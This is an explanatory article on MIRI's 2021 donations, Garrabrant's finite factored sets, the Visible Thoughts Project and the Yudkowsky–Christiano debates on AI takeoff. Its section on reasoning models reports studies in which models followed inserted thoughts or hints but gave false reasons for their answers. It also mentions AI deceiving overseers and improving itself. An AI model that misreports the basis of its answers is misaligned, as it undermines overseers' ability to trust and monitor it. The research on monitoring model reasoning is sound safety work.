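# MIRI in 2021: cryptocurrency donations, the Visible Thoughts Project and the Yudkowsky dialogues

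## The 2021 donations and the state of MIRI's research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk of advanced AI causing human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000. In 2021 Nate Soares ran it, and Yudkowsky was still its senior researcher. That year MIRI received about $20 million in cryptocurrency, offered a $1.2 million bounty for a new kind of training data, and began to publish long written debates between Yudkowsky and researchers who thought AI was less dangerous than he did or expected it to arrive more gradually. It had just given up on what had been its main research programme since 2017.

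Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all the intellectual work that people do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. MIRI's staff thought this was much harder than it sounds, because a system selected for doing well at one thing may end up pursuing another. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) compared this to evolution, which selected for genes that spread but produced humans with other goals, who invented birth control.

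### The research begun in 2017

For years MIRI specialised in agent foundations, mathematical research on what goals, beliefs, choice and time mean for a reasoning system. The aim was what Soares called "deconfusion", which meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Nobody at MIRI expected a theorem to yield a safe AGI directly. Soares's favourite example of deconfusion was logical induction, a MIRI result on how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. It had no practical use for AI engineers, and he did not claim that it did.

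In 2017 MIRI added a research programme that was more ambitious and closer to engineering. Almost all modern AI comes from gradient descent, a procedure in which a computer measures how wrong a neural network's answers are, adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. This produces a working network without explaining how it works. Soares described the new programme as a search for a different basis for building capable systems, one that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but that people could understand and direct from the start. It did not have to be as fast or as efficient. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make transparent without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI, and they tried to turn some of the deeper alignment problems into computer experiments. They wrote much of the code in Haskell,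 a language with close ties to mathematical logic.

Outsiders know little more than that, because in 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", keeping results inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. Soares had several reasons. He thought half-formed ideas were of little use to other people, as Faraday's laboratory notes were until Maxwell put them into equations, and writing them up took time. He also thought that a real understanding of how to aim a powerful system might help people build one sooner. And MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the discussion private. He conceded that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, get criticism and persuade donors, and he expected MIRI to face most of those drawbacks in full.

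In its year-end strategy update, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because progress was slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares could not say whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself, and outsiders could not judge because the work was unpublished. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began exploring alternatives. The leadership was no more hopeful than before about other people's approaches, so it had nothing obvious to switch to. It described MIRI as "regrouping" and listed possible next steps, including housing a range of unrelated approaches or committing to a new one if a good one turned up.

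MIRI was also considering leaving Berkeley. Many of its researchers had spent the pandemic living and working together in rural places and liked it. The Bay Area's housing costs and government were further reasons not to return.

### Two gifts in May 2021

MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* describes two donations. An anonymous investor, who had already given $1.01 million in 2017, sent 3,001 MKR tokens, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the money in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 from 2025. Vitalik Buterin unexpectedly gave 1,050 ETH, worth $4,378,159, the day before the announcement.

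Both gifts were in cryptocurrencies on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly) that Buterin invented and co-founded. Ethereum's own currency is ether, or ETH, but other projects can issue tokens on it too. One of them, MakerDAO, runs a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. Its governance token, MKR, gives holders votes on how the project is run. The prices work out to roughly $5,200 per MKR and $4,170 per ETH. MIRI sold the MKR after receiving it, so a later fall in the token's price could not reduce the value of that gift.

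The gifts totaled $19,970,988. In December MIRI had guessed that it would spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, so the total was enough for 2.7 to 3.3 years at that rate. Because of the cap, though, only $6.88 million was available in the first year, about one year's budget.

MIRI had not been poor before this. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that supports work on catastrophic risks, and two figures for its support in 2020 are easy to muddle. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $7,703,750, whereas MIRI's December update counted $4.38 million received from it that year. The grant was for two years. MIRI (2020) added about $1.06 million still due from a 2019 grant, which makes $8.76 million, and half of that is $4.38 million a year. (Buterin's gift happens to round to the same number.)

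That support had come with reservations. Some years earlier, Open Philanthropy had commissioned reviews from eight academics and concluded that the agent foundations agenda had made limited progress. It also tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. For those reasons, it decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year. Its later grants were much larger, but the 2021 donations gave MIRI, for the first time, several years of funding that did not depend on Open Philanthropy's opinion of its research.

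The effect is plain in the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, here in millions of dollars:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.76 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.84 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.56 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.91 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.86 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 1.53 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

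The two gifts made up just over three quarters of the $25.77 million that donors contributed in 2021. MIRI must have booked the MKR money all at once, since the total could not otherwise be that high. Reserves tripled, but spending fell in 2021 and again in 2022. MIRI had just lost faith in its main project and had no obvious use for the money. It set some aside for the bounty, and Yudkowsky remarked that more money would not obviously help.

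The gifts did let MIRI spend more than it raised for several years. From 2022 to 2024 it took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million. Without the two gifts, its net assets at the end of 2024 would have been about $4.7 million below zero, so it would have had to find other donors or shrink. Buterin's gift alone was more than four times the $946,981 that MIRI's appeal at the end of 2018 (MIRI, 2018) raised from 345 donors. At the end of 2024 MIRI reported that it had held no formal fundraiser since 2019, which it attributed to the support it received in 2020 and 2021 and to its reduced research ambitions.

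MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. In 2023 it turned to public communication and policy, having concluded that technical work was going far too slowly and that only an international halt to frontier AI research was likely to prevent a catastrophe. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and end the year with reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. According to the filing, it spent $6.51 million. More than a third of the remaining money was the last part of the MKR gift, which became available in 2025 under the donor's terms. MIRI opened a fundraiser again that year.

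### Finite factored sets

In the newsletter thanking its two donors, MIRI also announced its main published result of 2021, a theory by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant called finite factored sets. The theory is part of agent foundations, which had continued alongside the 2017 projects and produced two other new frameworks in 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames concern how to divide a situation into an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, concerns how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis one can consider. Garrabrant said that finite factored sets excited him about as much as logical induction had.

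Its subject is time, which Garrabrant studied because he wanted a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. When someone predicts such an agent's decision, or the agent proves things about its own behaviour, it is not obvious whether the decision comes before or after the facts it depends on, and clock time does not settle the question. Filan (2021), in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, introduced the theory as a way to model such dependencies without first assuming notions like "belief" or "agency".

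The standard tool for this kind of question is the causal graph, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable is a point, and arrows run from causes to effects. With enough variables, one can sometimes work out which way the arrows go from the pattern of correlations. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, admired the method but objected that someone has to supply the list of variables first. For example, a doctor who has misidentified a symptom will put the wrong variables in the graph.

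Garrabrant starts instead from a bare finite set S of possible situations. A variable is any way of sorting S into groups or, equivalently, any question about a situation. A factorisation of S is a collection of questions, called factors, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one situation. The factors play the part of basic, independent facts. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be factorised into "small or large?" and "even or odd?". Small and odd gives 1, while large and even gives 2. A set of four has four factorisations, a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹, and a set whose size is a prime number has only one.

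The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine the value of X. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. X is before Y if h(X) is contained in h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains other factors. In his talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant compared histories to past light cones in physics. An event's past light cone is the region of space and time from which something could have influenced it. If an event can affect a later one, its cone lies inside the later event's cone.

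Two bits are enough to see it work. Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose that V is independent of X, and that V is not constant. Then X is strictly before Y, and the proof takes only a few steps:

1. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so none of those factors is in h(V). All of h(X) therefore lies inside h(Y), and X is before Y.
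3. V can likewise be worked out from X and Y, so by the same reasoning all of h(V) lies inside h(Y).
4. Since V varies, h(V) has at least one factor in it. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

Suppose, for example, that the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 turn up 56, 14, 6 and 24 per cent of the time. The bits then differ in 20 per cent of cases whether the first bit is 0 or 1, but they differ in about 10 per cent of cases when the second bit is 0 and 37 per cent when it is 1. The second bit looks like a noisy copy of the first, so the theory places the first bit before the second. Pearl's method, given only X and Y, finds a correlation but cannot determine their order, because it does not treat the XOR as a variable.

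The same argument gives an impossible result for two independent fair coins. Their XOR is independent of each coin, so the argument would put each coin strictly before the other. The central theorem, which Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem, links orthogonality to independence under every probability distribution in which the factors are independent. Inferring structure from a single table of data therefore requires assuming that the independences in it are not numerical coincidences. Pearl's method relies on a similar assumption.

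Readers also questioned whether "before" was the right word. One commenter on the talk imagined Bob looking into ten envelopes and then telling Alice what was in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on fewer envelopes, so by the definition it comes strictly before Bob's, even though she got it from him. Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was part of why he spoke of time rather than causality. The relation is perhaps better understood as "depends on fewer basic facts". It is still useful for telling basic concepts from derived ones, which Garrabrant cared about. If an object's colour and the digit printed on it are independent, the theory places both before their XOR, so the XOR counts as the artificial property.

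The clearest gain over causal graphs is in handling variables that other variables determine completely. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with three variables: a list of measurements, their average, and a noisy average, which is the average plus some random noise. Once either the list or the average is known, the other adds no information about the noisy average. The rules that govern causal graphs would then force the noisy average to be independent of the list and the average together, which it is not. No causal graph can therefore represent all of these facts at once. The same problem arises whenever a model contains both fine detail and a summary of it, such as the energies of the particles in a gas and the gas's temperature.

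That paper is the main work built on the theory so far. It recasts factored sets in the ordinary language of probability and shows how to turn any causal graph into a factored space. It also proves that its test for independence, unlike the one for graphs, remains exact when some variables are functions of others. The classic theorem about causal graphs follows as a special case. Other researchers have worked on extending the theory to infinite sets, the subject of *Countably Factored Spaces*, and on whether a computer can always determine what comes before what. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in using the theory to study what goes on inside neural networks, but they do not attempt it.

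## The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 MIRI offered $1.2 million, which it could easily afford after that year's donations, for a collection of annotated stories. It wanted to test a hypothesis about language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. The hypothesis was that a model trained on stories whose authors wrote down their reasoning as they worked might produce its own thoughts while generating its output, and that people might be able to read and alter those thoughts.

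Many proposals for aligning AI depend on people being able to follow something like a system's thoughts, so that they may notice, for example, early signs that it is deceiving them. Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for such plans, but he and Yudkowsky wanted evidence about whether modern AI could work through readable thoughts at all. He called the project less ambitious than the research of Chris Olah, who was examining the insides of neural networks directly. MIRI would leave the network a black box and train it to write out readable steps.

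### One step of a story

The stories were text adventures, games in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" replies with what happens next. The game AI Dungeon already used a language model as its dungeon master. Soares chose the format because writing English paragraphs was among the things AI did best in 2021, and because an introspective author can often explain why a story should go one way rather than another.

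In a thought-annotated run, the author also writes down the dungeon master's thoughts, which the player never sees. MIRI's example takes place at a magical academy that zombies are about to attack. The dungeon master starts by noting that the player needs some background and a first hint of trouble. The dungeon master then writes the prompt, which is the text the player sees. In it, the player's character is following a roommate called Lior to breakfast on the first day of classes when someone shouts in the distance. The dungeon master records a few facts to remember, such as Lior's name. The player's action is to ask what the noise was. The dungeon master works out that the question is for Lior and completes the step by writing the outcome, which restates the action as part of the story.

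The next step begins with more thoughts. The shout came from Morven, a hot-tempered fire mage who has just found a zombie. Lior recognises the voice but knows nothing about the zombie, so he will worry about fire. In the prompt that follows, he says he hopes nobody is about to burn the academy down.

Some of these thoughts are about the fictional world, and others are about how to tell the story. In its guide for writers, MIRI called the first kind Watsonian and the second Doylist, after the narrator and the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories. If asked why Holmes met a thief in an alley, Watson would say the thief was walking home from the pub, while Conan Doyle would say the plot had stalled and Holmes needed a clue. What Lior knows about Morven is Watsonian, and the decision to open with a hint of trouble is Doylist. Authors could also record moments when the dungeon master noticed that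 the story had nowhere to go and had to back up.

### The planned experiment

MIRI intended to retrain an existing language model on the finished runs. It guessed that the model would need to be about as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and accepted that even GPT-3 might not be able to use the data.

Let *h* be the story so far, including the earlier thoughts, *t* the next thought, and *s* the next piece of story text. One mode of the model would learn to predict *t* from *h*, and another would learn to predict *s* from *h* and *t*. Training would reduce the log loss of each, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what the author actually wrote. The loss is zero when *p* = 1 and rises as *p* falls. During a game the two modes would take turns, so each piece of story would follow a thought that an operator could read.

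Soares set no numerical threshold for success. He hoped that an untrained observer could read the thoughts and accurately predict what would happen next, and could sometimes explain why something had happened. He also wanted to be able to control how the story changed by editing a thought. In the academy story, for example, someone might edit the note about Lior so that he knows about the zombie. If the model was using its thoughts, Lior should then talk about zombies instead of fire.

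### The money and the search for managers

MIRI wanted runs of about 1,000 steps. Each step would have roughly 250 words of thoughts and 50 words of prompt, so a run would total 300,000 words and take a skilled author about two months. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs that Yudkowsky or his delegates accepted, and $1 million for the next hundred. Whoever won the $1 million would pay the writers out of it and keep the rest.

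MIRI arranged the payment this way because it also wanted to find managers. Soares thought MIRI was limited most by its capacity to carry out projects. Yudkowsky had several ideas that seemed worth pursuing, but few people could understand the point of one and lead the work without constantly coming back to him. Anyone who could recruit and organise enough writers for a hundred runs would have shown that they could do this, and could expect a job offer.

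Soares thought that training on written thoughts might make models more capable as well as more understandable, and MIRI's policy was to try such projects privately first. It tried to do this one itself in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. MIRI then decided to go public because other people were publishing similar results and the likely gain in capability was modest.

### Objections

Readers on LessWrong, the forum where MIRI also posted the announcement, raised several problems. One was that authors might write the story first and invent the reasons afterwards, which would teach a model to rationalise. A commenter suggested having one person write the thoughts and another write the text that followed. The two people who wrote MIRI's 30-page sample had taken turns in this way and found that it quickly exposed any thought that left the next prompt too vague. Someone who had tried annotating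 finished text reported that it was harder than writing down real thoughts. Another suggestion was to have a second team write fake thoughts for an existing run and see whether judges could tell them from the originals. If the judges could not, the data might teach a model only to sound thoughtful.

Other readers doubted that the model would use the thoughts, even if the authors had. It might predict thoughts by one internal process and story text by another, and people would then mistake a plausible commentary for an account of how the model produced the story. Defenders of the project answered that each thought came before the text it concerned, so the model would have the thought available when it wrote the text. They added that changing the thoughts would show whether they affected the text. This is a fair reply, but it offers a way to detect the problem, not to prevent it. The planned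 training would reward the model for using a thought only as far as the thought helped it predict the author's next words.

The longest argument was about size. A researcher from EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models, pointed out that models could then take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while a run would fill about 600 pages. In her experience, many short examples taught a model more than a few long ones. Short stories would also be easier to commission, and less would be lost if a writer gave up. She thought a million-dollar, multi-year effort was a badly designed pilot. Another researcher recommended starting with something nearly free, such as adding titles and web addresses to ordinary training text, and then paying people to comment on existing books.

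Yudkowsky replied that long stories are easier to write per page, because a short one has to bring its plot to a point within a few steps. He also wanted data for the AI that MIRI feared, which would be able to read whole books. He thought a method of making AI transparent would spread only if developers found it useful for something else, such as keeping a long story coherent. He was right that the limit on length was temporary, since some models could take in an entire run at once by early 2024, but that did not help anyone produce the data in 2022. He conceded that MIRI would gladly take good shorter runs and pay for them in proportion.

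This concession also partly addressed a complaint about risk. Under the original terms, a writer could spend two months on a run only to find that MIRI disliked it or that ten others had finished first. Pay was also a problem, since the first ten runs would earn about 6.7 cents a word and the next hundred only 3.3 cents, before the organiser took a share. One commenter put the usual rate for short fiction at 6 to 10 cents a word, and doubted that skilled writers would choose this more unusual work for less.

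### What became of the bounty

In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial run, from a team led by a LessWrong user called Vanilla_cabs. It had 266 steps and earned $5,320, or $20 a step. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for new runs at $10 a step, the same rate as $1 million divided over a hundred full runs. By then the contest had become ordinary piecework. According to MIRI's guide, applicants got $100 for an outline and a sample of six to eight steps, then $50 for five more steps if reviewers liked the first batch, and then a contract. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023.

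MIRI closed the project in May 2024. It had hoped to get a useful dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but reported that "Neither hope played out" (MIRI, 2024). Machine learning had also advanced, so data that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI thanked "many writers" but did not say how many runs they had finished, and it does not appear to have released the collection. A few pieces are public, including the sample and the partial run by Vanilla_cabs's team.

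MIRI never reported training a model on the data, so the project's failure is weak evidence about the hypothesis. It is better evidence that managers were hard to find, since MIRI searched for two and a half years with a seven-figure prize on offer and did not find one.

### How models came to write out their reasoning

In January 2022, two months after MIRI's announcement, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described another way to get models to write out their thoughts, called chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked examples, with the reasoning spelled out, in front of a question. Large models then wrote out their own reasoning and solved more problems. The method took a handful of examples instead of 30 million words, and no retraining.

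Reasoning models followed in late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview. Developers train them mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Soares had been right that visible thoughts might make models more capable. But the thoughts in these models are mostly not copies of what human authors wrote, and rewarding correct answers does not directly require the reasoning to be an accurate account of how the model reached them. Many companies now show users only a summary of the reasoning.

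Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it "reflects the intermediate information the model relied on" (*Measuring AI Reasoning*, 2026). In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues ran a test close to MIRI's test of changing a thought. They asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted a thought at the start of the model's reasoning that it should leave Einstein out, either because the model hated humans or for a milder reason, such as pseudoscientists having misused his name. Across 50 such questions, the share of answers with the expected item fell from more than 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the type of reason.

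The written thoughts did affect the answers, though this was an easy test because the inserted thought was close to an order and a list of favourites has no correct answer that might have led the model to disregard it. When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models often did not give the real reason. They cited the hatred of humans in 1 to 18 per cent of cases and the milder reasons in 14 to 71 per cent. Otherwise they gave false reasons, such as a wish to cover a variety of fields. The real reason was in the written reasoning, which supports MIRI's idea of watching a model's thoughts instead of asking it to explain itself afterwards.

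The experiment cannot show whether a model's ordinary reasoning mentions everything that influences it, because the researchers put the influence into the text themselves. Other tests suggest that ordinary reasoning does not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which researchers put hints in the question and found that models often followed the hints without mentioning them.

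Du and colleagues tested whether a reader can tell which steps matter. They cut off a model's solution after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect. The second, which questioned the position of a particular point, raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models that read the solutions picked out the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. The models studied were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so larger ones may behave differently.

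The evidence on whether reinforcement learning helps is mixed. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed arguments into the reasoning of 12 open models and classed 49.7 per cent of the outputs as unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer were inconsistent. Adding reinforcement learning to a model's earlier training could make this worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a test that removed steps. Fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models, compared with 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks in OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The two tests measure different things. A good reasoner should go wrong without its own steps but should also resist a bad argument. Under Han and colleagues' definition, however, a model that spots the planted error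 and returns to its original view counts as unfaithful.

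## The debates over how soon and how suddenly AGI would come

In November 2021, the month of the bounty, MIRI also began publishing the MIRI Conversations, chat logs in which Yudkowsky argued about AI with well-informed people who disagreed with him. Most of the chats took place that autumn on Discord, a messaging service, and MIRI posted them with little editing. Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations* groups them into three parts. Yudkowsky's main partner in the first part was Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. In the second it was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and by then ran his own research group. Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, all connected with Open Philanthropy, also took part, as did Soares, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. When the last logs came out in early 2022, MIRI invited readers to question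 the participants.

Ngo's sessions dealt mostly with how hard alignment is, and Christiano's with takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky expected takeoff to be abrupt, while Christiano expected it to be gradual, which might give people time to practise alignment on weaker systems.

### Gradual or sudden

Yudkowsky had debated a version of this question with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades or centuries, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky's best-known counterargument was recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. When he and Ngo revisited that debate, Yudkowsky said that AI had advanced faster than Hanson's arguments allowed, but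 that the reason was more mundane than self-improvement. He had overlooked how far companies could get by running a program on thousands of chips. He still thought self-improvement would make AI far more capable than people once it was clever enough.

Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would be gradual. He reasoned that a worse version of a technology usually comes first because it is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as big an effect on the world as a good one. Powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He made this testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

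To double in four years, output must grow about 19 per cent a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). At the recent rate of about 3 per cent, doubling takes 23 years.

The gradual progress Christiano expected could still be fast. In the first session, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed a point at which AI would make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. Christiano thought it might take only another six months for AI to double the speed again, and then three. If the intervals kept halving, an endless series of doublings that began with one of 12 months would fit into two years. Christiano ruled out a sudden jump without weaker precursors. He argued that years before a system could improve itself explosively in a day, another would have been able to do it in a month, and would have done so first.

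He also expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by then. Surprises like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, happen when a large laboratory enters a field where only a few small teams had worked. In a crowded industry, somebody has usually already made the easy gains.

Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful system would have a slightly worse predecessor, but he denied that the predecessor's effect would be only slightly smaller. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the reaction dies away if every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, and it grows if they lead to 1,001. After 10,000 generations, the dying reaction is about 22,000 times smaller than it was and the growing one about 22,000 times larger, though the two reactors are almost identical. He also said that nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per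 cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky's most important example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the same machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world, so a small change in design can evidently bring many abilities at once. Christiano considered this the best argument for sudden takeoff, but still a weak one, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI for it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear plants either. He argued that the human case shows what kinds of mind are possible, and that AI developers might come across such a mind too. The two did not settle the point in the log.

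Yudkowsky also rejected Christiano's test. He thought regulation would keep most of AI's benefits out of the economy, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes years. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI that could ignore the rules killed everyone, which makes his view hard to check beforehand.

Cotra joined Christiano and Yudkowsky a week later and spent much of the session trying to work out where they disagreed. The three discussed how long an AI system would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. A weak enough system would never manage it. Cotra suggested that, as systems became more capable, Yudkowsky expected the time needed to drop from "never" to something fairly short, while Christiano expected it to drop to a very long time and then keep shrinking. Christiano said this was probably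 the main difference.

She also asked what Yudkowsky would think if humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. He said intelligence would then be less dangerous by default, but he wanted to know why elephants, whose brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, had not developed human-level intelligence first. Christiano replied that large bodies need large brains to run them. He guessed that elephants would have become intelligent within about 100 million years if primates had not done so first. In a later session, Shulman added that intelligence is less useful to an animal without hands.

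The history of Go changed Christiano's view a little. He first put AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, about five years ahead of the earlier trend. After going through DeepMind's figures, he raised this to about ten, and agreed that ten was much bigger than five. He still attributed the jump to how little money had been spent on Go before DeepMind.

Rob Bensinger, the MIRI staff member who edited the logs, raised another objection when Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked again. He did not see why the small effects of past innovations should count against the possibility that some undiscovered algorithm can do science efficiently, since whether one can is a fact about the world. In the session on technology forecasting and gradualism, he asked about Christiano's claim that so few people were trying to build an aeroplane when the Wright brothers did because theirs needed a lot more work before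 it mattered. Bensinger asked whether Christiano meant that people could foresee how little the inventors would earn. If so, competition makes progress smooth only where competitors can tell in advance which approach will be profitable. Yudkowsky doubted that they usually can, and thought someone might spend a billion dollars on the right approach to AGI before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

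### The Olympiad bet

Christiano objected to the claim that events like AlphaGo had surprised people like him, and offered to bet on almost anything. The two men struggled to find a subject to bet on, because both forecast the near future by extending current trends. In November 2021 they finally found a disagreement over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students get nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano at first gave AI less than a 4 per cent chance of meeting the challenge by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent.

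In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would reach gold-medal level in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the normal time limits. After looking at past problems and medal thresholds, he raised his forecast to 8 per cent. He later treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 per cent.

The stake was credibility, measured in bits. To score an outcome, one takes the probability that each man gave it, divides one by the other, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

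- If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If it did not, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), which is about 0.13, or an eighth of a bit.

An observer who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky without one. Christiano soon stopped recommending such a large change because neither of them had thought about the subject very carefully.

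In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems within the time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to "yes" with Christiano's confirmation. He had written in advance that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, so by his own account he had lost more than a bit of credit.

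His separate forecast, a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem", did better. He had defined this in advance as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In either case, problem 3 would count instead. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed. But that year problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, and neither company's model solved it. One commenter, a juror for a similar contest, had warned in 2022 that a machine might score 35 points without being remotely able to solve a combinatorial problem 6.

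Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new ability. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one rated 50. AI had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring and one rated 40 in 2024, so the contest had no problem in the range where a new ability would have shown. Epoch AI granted that five complete proofs, with one submission for each, were a real gain in reliability. The ratings are a good reason not to see the medals as a leap over the models of a few months before, but they do not excuse a forecast made in 2021, which had to allow for all the progress in between.

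The bet was a better test of views on AI progress in mathematics than of views on takeoff. Christiano pointed out that few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so even he would not have expected smooth progress there.

### Biological anchors

Cotra had already produced the most detailed forecast of when powerful AI would come, in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI. She defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her method had four steps:

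1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Her central figure was 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Use biology to guess how much computing it would take to train a transformative model. A brain does about 10²⁴ operations while a child grows up and learns, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history did about 10⁴¹. Between these extremes Cotra placed estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's power, and gave them 65 per cent of the weight.
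3. Allow for better algorithms, which she assumed would halve the computing needed every two to three years.
4. Work out when somebody could afford it. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 per cent of American output.

This gave a median date of around 2050.

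Yudkowsky replied in December 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI will need, because the two will use it differently. He compared this to the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts, and said nobody forecasts AGI by asking when computers will use that much power. He also said that forecasters tend to put AGI about 30 years away, as Cotra had.

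Yudkowsky's main precedent was a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that a humanlike computer needed 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky said that Moravec was right about the hardware, but that humanlike AI hadn't arrived by 2010 because nobody had the algorithms. Christiano and colleagues had already argued about this example in September. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the $1,000 computer, which would put his forecast at about 2030 and make it look rather good.

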